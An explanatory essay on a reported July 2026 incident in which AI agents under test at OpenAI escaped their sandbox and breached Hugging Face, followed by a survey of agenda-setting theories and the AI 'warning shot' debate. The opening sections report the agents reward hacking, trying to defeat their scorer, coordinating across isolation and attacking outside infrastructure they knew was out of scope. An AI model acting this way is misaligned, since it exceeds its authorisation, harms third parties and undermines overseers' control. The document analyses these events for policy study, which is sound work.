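# From one AI incident to public concern about AGI: framing, attribution and the limits of analogy

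## What it means to generalise from an AI incident to AGI-level risk

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out long tasks with little human direction. The break-in was an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, outside what its developer or user intended or authorised. Some people saw it as a security failure at one company, while others saw it as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They also saw it as evidence about AGI-level risk, the risk that such AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

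Generalising here means treating the Hugging Face incident as information about systems far more capable than the ones that caused it. Whether people make that inference is a separate question from whether they should.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped to the public internet on 8 July, and Hugging Face's production systems were compromised on 11–13 July.

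The public learned of this in stages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only that day, and announced on 21 July that its models were the source (OpenAI, 2026). So for five days the public knew that an AI had carried out the attack, but not whose AI it was or whether a criminal had launched it.

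The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the agents also reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material.

The scale of the agents' cooperation was more surprising. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them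 joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale, powered the rest.

Those figures come from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that these agents made errors and may have given too charitable an account.

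The accounts differ slightly on the agents' apparent motive, meaning the purpose stated in their written reasoning. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks worked out within hours how to produce a passing answer without doing the task. Their reasoning then focused on the possibility that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead gives looking up solutions online as a primary reason, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports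 both motives, with learning about the scorer the most common reason in the transcripts and finding particular solutions a rarer one. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

### Four steps from the event to a policy

To get from these facts to a conclusion about AGI, and from there to a law or a pause in development, a person has to accept four claims:

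1. The AI caused the event, rather than a person who directed it or a faulty set-up around it.
2. Other current AI systems would do the same in similar conditions.
3. More capable systems would do it with much worse results, up to catastrophe.
4. A given policy is therefore needed.

The claim about cause is a matter of attribution, the judgement of what or who caused an event and who is responsible for it. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The instructions restricted them to one intended method, and METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. That is a fairly strong case for blaming the AI. The case for blaming the set-up is also strong. OpenAI gave the agents unusually large budgets for reasoning and a test on which no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks; 93% of the tasks that came up on the message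 board were among those 198. Staff had traced an earlier improvised message board to an ExploitGym run on 27 June and let the run continue, one of several missed signals that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picks out. Afterwards OpenAI repeated the test under the instructions and tool settings of its commercial products, and found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. (This is the company's own experiment on its own models.)

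California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, blamed people for the incident. He called it "the predictable result of an internal culture", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on his allegations. But a careless test and a misbehaving model could both have contributed. Carelessness explains why nothing stopped the agents, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they set off in that direction. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI itself concluded the failure was one of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security.

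Someone who attributes an incident entirely to the test set-up need not draw conclusions about AI in general, since one company's carelessness is little evidence about it. They can still generalise from that company to others, rather than from one AI system to others. If haste and competition caused the carelessness, other companies under the same pressure may run equally careless tests on stronger models.

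Whether other current systems would do the same depends on both their capabilities and their tendencies. OpenAI wrote that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities. As for tendencies, the company describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and agents that led one another astray. It also says that reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route its designers did not intend, occurs in all current frontier models. These claims are compatible if reward hacking is widespread in mild forms but becomes severe only under special conditions.

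The research model had an unusual history. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, partly while an earlier unauthorised message board was in operation, so it may have picked up the habit there. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, and METR notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times and disclosed only 27 of those cases. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In any case, they would be evidence only about OpenAI's models. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

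OpenAI's response to the lawsuit itself generalises from the incident. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson complained that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This has some force as a defence of the company, but it makes the incident more worrying because it implies that the problem lies in the technology and not just in one company's lapse.

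The claim about more capable systems has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI reports that reward hacks have grown more complex as models have improved, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose over the course of one training run. These trends cover a small range of ability, and the claim holds only if they continue far beyond it. The claim also requires a second inference, from worse break-ins to catastrophe. A system that breaks into a company to pass a test has shown that it will cross a line for a small reward, but it has not shown any interest in power for its own sake. A pessimist will reply that it need not have any, because access, credentials and information are useful for nearly any goal, and OpenAI found agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected these for the group. An optimist can point to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked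 on the company's post-mortem and told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", or to Greenblatt's observation that the agents seldom tried to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances was also outside METR's remit.

People who know the incident well disagree about AGI-level risk, though not about what happened in July. In November, Clément Delangue, who runs the firm that the agents attacked, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot (an event short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act against a larger AI danger) and possibly the last.

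Agreement about the danger does not settle the policy either, because the choice also depends on what a measure would cost, whether it would work and what people are willing to give up. Delangue argues for open models as part of the answer, but someone who shares his view of the incident could easily think that open models give more people the ability to repeat it. People can also support a policy without accepting the claim about more capable systems. Bonta's case rests on present dangers to infrastructure, institutions and the public, and on what he says were misleading statements, so he could win it even if the judge thought AGI was impossible. Sometimes people reason in the other direction, from AGI risk to the incident. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used warnings about existential risk to bolster his inquiry into the incident.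 The four claims therefore make up one particular argument, which relies on AGI, and many people reach the same policy conclusion without it.

Each claim calls for its own evidence, and the evidence that would justify it differs from the evidence that people believe it.

| Claim | Evidence on whether it is true | Evidence on whether people accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI caused the event | Agents' logs; repeat runs of the test with one condition changed | Experiments on how people divide blame between an AI and its maker |
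| Other current systems would do the same | The same test on other companies' models; records of similar incidents | Experiments on whether one system's failure lowers trust in others |
| More capable systems would do worse | Comparisons across generations of models; theory about what very capable systems would pursue | Experiments on how risk is described; surveys about catastrophe |
| A given policy is needed | Estimates of what the policy would prevent and cost | Polls on that policy; opinion after accidents with other technologies |

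Much of the middle column is still empty for the Hugging Face incident. METR has called for investigations that trace an agent's misbehaviour to the specific training that reinforced it, which The Decoder says could take weeks or months. The public forms its opinion sooner than that, based on descriptions of the event.

Those descriptions involve framing, which means selecting aspects of an event to suggest a cause, a judgement and a remedy. "Seven hundred AI agents organised themselves and attacked a company" and "a company switched off its safeguards, set its software an impossible test and missed the alarms" are both fair descriptions of what happened in July 2026. Readers of the first may wonder what the next model will do, while readers of the second may think about suing the company.

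### Attention, concern, belief and support for a policy

"The incident changed public opinion" can mean at least four things, which don't have to happen together: people paid attention to the event, they became more concerned about AI, more of them came to believe in AGI-level risk, or more of them supported some policy.

People can change their minds about AI regulation without changing their view of AGI, and vice versa, as two hypothetical siblings show. A dentist reads about the break-in on 21 July and follows the story for a week. She tells a pollster she is "very" worried about AI, but she said the same in June because her son's chatbot already bothered her. She still finds human extinction far-fetched, but she now wants a law requiring AI companies to report any escape from a test. Her brother, a programmer, spends ten minutes on the story. He is struck that the agents organised themselves,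 and he privately raises his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 5%. He wants no new law because he trusts regulators even less than he trusts OpenAI. A poll that asked only about the law would record the dentist's change of mind and miss the change in her brother's view of AGI.

This is partly because each of the four has a different limit. An AI incident competes with other news for attention. Concern may not rise much among people who were already very worried. Belief in AGI-level risk requires accepting the claim about more capable systems, which the dentist never considered. People can support a reporting law simply because they think somebody should have been told.

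Salience is a further complication. It is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues, which differs from how worried they say they are when asked. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, and concern by asking how worried they are about AI. The dentist would say she was "very" worried in June, July and December. But she might name AI as the most important problem only in the last week of July, and go back to naming the price of groceries by August.

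## Theories of how a single event changes public attention

Political scientists and psychologists have tried since the 1970s to explain why an issue can fill the news for a week and then drop out of it. Their best-known theories deal with when an event leads to a new policy, who uses the event, how long the public stays interested, and why some accidents frighten people far more than the damage would suggest. Because most of this work is about attention and policy, it can help predict whether a break-in by AI agents leads to a hearing in Congress, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the break-in persuades anyone that AGI is dangerous.

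### Kingdon: problems, policies and politics

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied health and transport policy in Washington to learn why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) grew out of the garbage-can model, an older account of organisations. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers move independently, and a decision happens when they come together, rather than when people start with a problem and search for the best solution. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also covers the model in its review of the field.

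Kingdon applied this to national government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his three "streams" of activity:

- Problems: conditions that people have come to think the government should do something about. Officials learn of them from statistics, complaints and crises.
- Policies: proposals that civil servants, academics and lobbyists work on for years, often with no particular crisis in mind.
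- Politics: elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests.

In Kingdon's theory, policymaking has three streams (problems, policies and politics) that run mostly independently of one another. An accident affects the problem stream directly, because it makes a condition hard to ignore. If a workable proposal already exists and politicians have a reason to act, a policy window opens, a short period in which advocates can join the three streams. Kingdon called these advocates policy entrepreneurs. They may be officials, campaigners or academics, and they spend much of their time waiting for a window. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, advises them to have the proposal ready and the problem well documented before the window opens.

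A proposal has to be ready before the event because public attention usually shifts before anyone can draft one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, and that most policy windows close before anyone exploits them. Specialists could easily take a year to write a sound rule on how AI companies must isolate agents during tests, while headlines about an incident last for weeks.

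Kingdon's theory implies that the content of a law passed after an incident may depend less on the incident than on what people had drafted beforehand. Delangue's case for the open models that Hugging Face hosts fits the pattern Kingdon would expect, in which someone with a solution attaches it to whatever problem is getting attention. The solution may be a good one, but it does not necessarily address the cause of the incident.

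Kingdon's theory implies that most of the measures officials adopt in the year after an AI incident will have been published before it. A major rule that specialists devised from scratch and legislators passed while attention was still high would count against the theory. So would a new law that passed even though the political climate was hostile and had not changed. The theory applies less well to lawsuits, since California's attorney general could sue OpenAI under existing law without waiting for new legislation.

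*Who Is a Stream* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) tries to make the streams less vague by assigning a different group of people to each one. Epistemic communities, who share specialist knowledge, define the problem. Instrument constituencies promote a favourite policy tool, such as licensing or audits, for any problem that arises. Advocacy coalitions fight politically over what to adopt. This makes the theory easier to test, because a researcher can check whether these people existed and were in contact before the incident, instead of deciding afterwards that the streams must have met.

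### Birkland: the groups that use an event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2019) notes that Kingdon arrived at the idea inductively and did not intend it for testing hypotheses.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, had defined focusing events more strictly two decades earlier. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible in future, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest.

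The last condition matters because officials and companies that hear of an accident first can prepare their explanation, and perhaps deal with the matter quietly, before their critics know about it. When everyone learns of it at the same time, outside groups start on more equal terms. The Hugging Face incident only partly meets this condition, because OpenAI had the agents' logs for weeks before the public got a detailed account of what the agents did.

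What follows an event depends on which groups are organised. Groups that want change present the event as proof that current policy has failed, which Birkland calls expanding the issue. Groups that benefit from current policy try to limit attention to the issue, for example by disputing the cause or calling the event a freak occurrence, which Birkland calls containing it. OpenAI's description of the break-in as an "outlier scenario" would count as containment, whether or not it is accurate.

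Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. All four can be sudden and destructive, but the groups concerned with them differ. Few people organise around hurricanes before one arrives, whereas environmental groups can respond to an oil spill by blaming a culprit and making demands. A spill may therefore start a long argument about regulation, while a more damaging hurricane leads mostly to relief money. Birkland claims only that events can lead groups to mobilise, and that differences between policy communities affect what follows.

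There are organised groups on several sides of the AI debate. AI safety organisations could already explain an event like the one in July by arguing that developers cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend, and that this failure will become more harmful as models get stronger. AI companies could already explain it by arguing that testing exists to find such failures. On Birkland's theory, if two AI incidents do similar damage, the one that fits an active group's existing explanation should take up more of the testimony in legislative hearings and stay on the agenda for longer. It would count against the theory if incidents that nobody campaigned on received as much testimony and stayed on the agenda for as long.

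The claim that campaigns draw public attention to an incident is hard to test because campaigners also choose incidents that are already in the news. If campaigning and attention are correlated, either could have caused the other. A fair test has to check whether the campaign began before attention rose.

Birkland's own definition seemed to imply that people have less room to argue about an event's cause when it happens at a definite place and time, but he disputes this in his 2019 paper. The Hugging Face incident supports him, because the blame is still unsettled even though the time and place are known. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, add that not every such event focuses attention, and that a change in policy also requires officials to learn something from the failure. An incident can therefore dominate the news for a month without changing policy.

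Some crises have no clear beginning. COVID-19 took over the agenda of the US Congress and the national news without fitting the classic definition of a focusing event. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, distinguishes fast-burning crises from creeping ones, and policy entrepreneurs who prepare for a crisis from those who react to it. AI could be a creeping crisis, with a long run of incidents that are each unremarkable alone. Researchers would then have no single date before and after which to compare public opinion.

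### Downs: why interest fades

Anthony Downs, an economist, was interested in the weeks and years after the headlines. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about American domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with whether the problems are getting better or worse. He called it the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

1. Pre-problem. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
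2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event makes people notice, and they believe that society can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would be expensive and that large groups would have to give something up.
4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it threatens them, and some get bored. Usually another issue is reaching its own stage of alarmed discovery.
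5. Post-problem. The issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

In Downs's account, people lose interest partly because the news moves on, but mainly because they discover in the third stage that the problem comes from arrangements they benefit from, as drivers did when they learned what caused smog. Someone who supports a pause in AI development in the week of an incident may feel differently after learning that the pause would delay a tool they use at work.

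Attention does not fall all the way back to its earlier level, however. During the period of alarm, politicians set up agencies and programmes, and these tend to outlast the public's interest. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for its campaign against poverty in the 1960s. Congress had replaced the office by 1975, but some of its programmes survived in other departments. The issue can also revive, or become attached to a newer one. Downs concluded that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention on average than problems the public has never discovered.

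Downs did not think every problem goes through the issue-attention cycle. Those that do generally share three characteristics: only a minority suffers much from them, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause them, and they are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being so. AI incidents currently fit the first two reasonably well, since few people have suffered directly and many use the products. But if a large share of workers lost their jobs to AI, most people would have a personal reason to keep paying attention, and Downs's theory would no longer predict a decline in attention.

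Of Downs's conditions for an issue to fade, a lack of excitement fits AI least well. Seven hundred agents attacking a company is a good story, and there may be more like it. Downs observed that concern about the causes of the American urban riots of the 1960s fell sharply once the riots stopped, or at least once television stopped showing them. Concern about AI might similarly last as long as dramatic incidents keep happening. He also expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone and the public could blame a small group of wealthy villains. People who worry about AGI-level risk would describe it in much the same way, although a future catastrophe is not visible as smog was.

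Downs gave no timetable for his issue-attention cycle, so testing it requires adding one. A reasonable version predicts that, if no comparable incident follows, the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem will lose at least half of its rise within six months and then settle somewhat above its starting point. Further incidents would restart the six-month period. The figures of half and six months are arbitrary, but without specific figures, almost any graph of public opinion could be interpreted as a cycle.

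### Signal value and the social amplification of risk

Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its size. Other people judge risk differently, and *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarised a decade of surveys on how they do it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many technologies and activities on qualities such as familiarity, controllability and the potential for catastrophe. The ratings varied along two main dimensions. One was dread, which combined a lack of control with the prospect of many deaths at once. The other was how unknown the risk was, meaning how new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science it was.

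Survey respondents also rated how far an accident with each technology would serve as a warning that similar or worse ones might follow. This is the accident's signal value, which is separate from the harm it did. Signal value tended to be high for technologies that people both dreaded and considered unknown.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) observes that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains. It contrasts this with a mishap at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory, which may hurt nobody but still alarm a country if people conclude that the experts do not understand the risk or cannot control it. That alarm can be reasonable, because a train crash adds little to a long record of crashes, whereas a new technology may have no record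 at all.

Events other than accidents can also have high signal value. Kasperson and colleagues list a scientific dispute over a study, which suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard, and an official's resignation on grounds of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something. Even a regulator's statement that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with others can make people think the managers do not care who gets hurt. The list also includes waste that spreads beyond the boundary of a hazardous site, from which people infer that nobody is in control. AI agents that get out of a test environment are a fairly close parallel, and people could draw the same conclusion before learning what the agents did next.

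Signal value is one part of this framework, which covers the whole route from an event to its effects on society. In the first stage, information passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call stations: scientists, agencies, news media, activists, and friends and colleagues. People at each station leave some things out, emphasise others and pass on a new message. Most people heard an account of the Hugging Face incident that had passed through the AI agents that read the transcripts, then through the investigators and the journalists.

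Four features of the information can strengthen public concern at this stage: how much there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols people associate with it. The amount may matter even when coverage is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

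The second stage is the public's response. People interpret the information using mental shortcuts and in light of their values, their group's loyalties and the event's signal value. They may avoid a place or product altogether. Their reactions lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost sales, which become news and start another round. The effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by over 25%. An incident at OpenAI might similarly hurt its competitors.

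The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that attracted relatively little public interest. An AI system that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice could do more harm than the July break-in but receive much less coverage.

Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a true risk that the public then distorts, so by "amplified" they do not mean "exaggerated". They count lost trust and costly regulation among an accident's real consequences. But they also make their framework hard to refute, because it can explain high concern as amplification and low concern as attenuation after the fact. They call it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leave it to a later theory to explain why some events are amplified more than others.

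Researchers can still get predictions from the theory by specifying the features of the event in advance. If signal value matters as much as Slovic believed, a new and poorly understood kind of AI failure should cause more concern than a familiar kind that does greater damage. If disputes amplify risk, concern should rise more when experts disagree in public about an incident than when they agree that it was minor, even if half of those who disagree are reassuring.

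A second break-in by AI agents would be more familiar than the July one, which should lower its signal value, but coverage would also remind people of July, which should raise their concern. Kasperson and colleagues describe both effects without indicating which is stronger, so their framework does not predict whether a repeated incident would raise or lower concern overall. High signal value also does not mean that people believe in AGI-level risk, since they may expect nothing worse than more break-ins.

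### Choosing the events before measuring the response

The main objection to research on focusing events is that it can be circular. If researchers call an event "focusing" only after they have seen attention rise, the claim that focusing events raise attention cannot be false. Testing the claim only on well-remembered AI incidents has the same problem, because those incidents were selected for the attention they drew. The idea of a policy window is also circular when the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's approach superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results.

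Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events, which a researcher can identify as sudden, rare and harmful without knowing how anyone reacted to them. The researcher writes down the criteria, collects every event that meets them, and only then measures attention. Events that drew no response are essential to include, because they may have the same features that supposedly made another incident famous.

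California's lawsuit points to a possible set of such events, the cases in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents in testing. The cases OpenAI disclosed could serve as a comparison group for the Hugging Face incident, if there is enough detail about them, but the undisclosed ones could not have focused public attention. The disclosed cases would be better than a list compiled from news reports, which would leave out incidents that the news ignored. But they all come from one company, so they could not show how the public treats AI incidents in general.

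Criteria set in advance still leave room for judgement. Birkland counts an event as harmful if it suggests that greater harm is possible in future, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI. A researcher who takes AGI-level risk seriously will include near misses that a sceptic would leave out. The best remedy is probably to have coders who have not seen the coverage rate actual damage and apparent future danger separately, and to report whether the results depend on the rating of future danger.

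### Predictions about AI incidents

The table applies the theories to AI incidents chosen in this way. The deadlines are additions, since none of the theories supplies one.

| Theory | Prediction about AI incidents | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams | Most measures that officials adopt within a year of an incident are ones somebody had proposed before it | Officials mostly adopt measures that specialists devised from scratch after the incident |
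| Birkland's focusing events | Of two incidents with similar damage, the one that organised groups take up gets more hearings and stays on the agenda longer | Incidents without a campaign get as much official attention, or campaigns begin only after attention has peaked |
| Downs's cycle: decline | With no comparable new incident, the share of people naming AI as the top problem loses at least half of its rise within six months | The rise lasts longer than that with no new incident to sustain it |
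| Downs's cycle: residue | Attention settles above its earlier level, and new offices or rules remain | Attention returns to its earlier level or below, and no new institution survives |
| Slovic's signal value | An unfamiliar kind of failure with little damage causes more concern than a familiar kind with more damage | Concern follows deaths, injuries and money lost, whatever the kind of failure |
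| Kasperson and colleagues' amplification | Concern rises more when experts dispute an incident in public than when they agree that it was minor | Public disputes leave concern unchanged or lower it |

A fall in attention after a few months would be consistent with both theories, since Kingdon expects policy windows to close and Downs expects people to lose interest, but they give different reasons for it. If Downs is right, interest should fall fastest among people who have just learned what they would have to give up for a remedy. A survey experiment could test this.

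If an incident is strange and nearly harmless, and no organised group takes it up, Slovic's theory implies that people will find it alarming, while Birkland's implies that Congress will pay it hardly any attention. Both could be right, since people can tell a pollster they are worried about something their representatives never discuss.

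## The debate over AI warning shots

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether a warning shot could persuade the world that AGI is dangerous. A warning shot is similar to Birkland's focusing event, but an event counts as one only if people respond to the larger danger it hints at. If Hugging Face installs better firewalls, for example, it is responding to the July break-in but not to the danger of AGI.

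### Warning signs, warning shots and fire alarms

Writers use several overlapping terms for events like this. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, separates three of them:

- Warning sign: any event that increases concern about a particular existential risk, even if it is not itself a catastrophe. The publication of a very persuasive book could be one.
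- Warning shot: a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk indirectly, by making people more concerned about future catastrophes.
- Fire alarm: a warning sign that creates common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, and everyone knows that everyone else does.

The Hugging Face incident was nowhere near a global catastrophe, so it was not a warning shot in this strict sense. But many people in the debate use the term more loosely to mean any event that could raise the alarm, including near misses.

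A risk awareness moment is a point in time after which the relevant audience is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The concern could come from an accident, a book or years of persuasion. The relevant audience depends on the measure. The heads of a few AI companies could agree among themselves to test their models more carefully, but a national law needs support in government and perhaps among voters. So July 2026 could have been a risk awareness moment for some AI researchers without being one for Congress.

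### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm

The idea of a fire alarm for AGI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AGI. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

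Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they all stay calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but it solves this problem because when it sounds, everyone knows at once that they can leave without embarrassment.

He argues that nothing will do this for AGI, because the smoke "is always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier for a machine than anyone had thought. They can draw either kind of conclusion from any later achievement. Experts also don't reliably notice when a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

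Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, not about whether it will be dangerous. A chess victory is evidence about ability, while the July break-in is also evidence about what AI agents will do without being asked. But his argument applies to incidents too, since people can always blame an incident on the test.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the fire alarm analogy, arguing that real fire alarms often fail to get people out of buildings (Grace, 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, the person who was alone got up to investigate, but the people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. Much of her evidence consists of videos, tweets and anecdotes, so it does not show how often people ignore alarms, but it does show that an alarm does not reliably get people to act when those around them stay put.

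Grace agrees that people hide their concern in front of others, but thinks this slows the response to a danger without stopping it. Evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes speaking up easier for the rest. An alarm can help by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. The July incident could help in the same way an official who was already worried about AI but had only thought experiments to cite.

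If Yudkowsky is right, public opinion should change little until something makes concern respectable all at once, which he doubts will happen. Grace's view implies that an incident can matter even if it convinces few people outright, because it makes others less embarrassed to voice concern.

### Near misses as reassurance

The essayist Gwern also objects, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a bug that engineers easily patched. Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and people made memes and songs about them.

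Gwern compares this to the normalisation of deviance, in which people in a dangerous industry repeatedly see something go wrong without serious results and conclude that it is safe to carry on. When a factory eventually explodes, investigators find a long list of ignored warnings. OpenAI's decision to let the June test run continue resembles this, since presumably nothing bad had yet come of the agents' message board.

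If "warning shot" just means an event that convinces people, the term is circular in the same way as "focusing event". A practical remedy is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests getting politicians or military leaders to agree beforehand that a particular demonstration, if it succeeded, would mean that "something needed to be done". They could still break the agreement, but they would have to explain why.

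### Eight conditions for an effective warning shot

In mid-2026, a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI set out eight conditions that an event would have to meet to produce an effective response:

1. Likely: the event is plausible given what people know now.
2. Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent the larger danger.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
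4. Sudden: people experience a single moment, and do not get used to the harm gradually.
5. Unexpected: it is well outside what the audience thought plausible.
6. Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development and does not make them want more of it.
8. Response availability: a well-formed policy already exists and has well-placed advocates.

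The researchers graded several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on these conditions. They left out response availability because it depends little on the kind of event.

A pandemic created with the help of AI would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and proving that a chatbot helped to design a virus would be harder than proving that the virus came from a laboratory. An AI company might have a record of the conversations, but it might also have deleted them or prefer to hide them, and a competent terrorist would use a model that nobody monitors. Even a clear link to AI might not cause a backlash, because scientists would be using AI to develop the vaccine.

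Military uses of AI mostly lack a single shocking moment. In 2017, the US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse surveillance data and find targets. An estimated 80,000 personnel now use it, but it spread slowly and much of its use is secret. Armed robots are more visible. In April 2026, Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the news media treated this mainly as a story about the defence industry. People frightened by footage of armed robots may blame the manufacturers or the army rather than the companies that develop advanced AI. They may also want more robots, because robots can take the place of soldiers who might be killed. If AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others, generals would probably want more such drones too.

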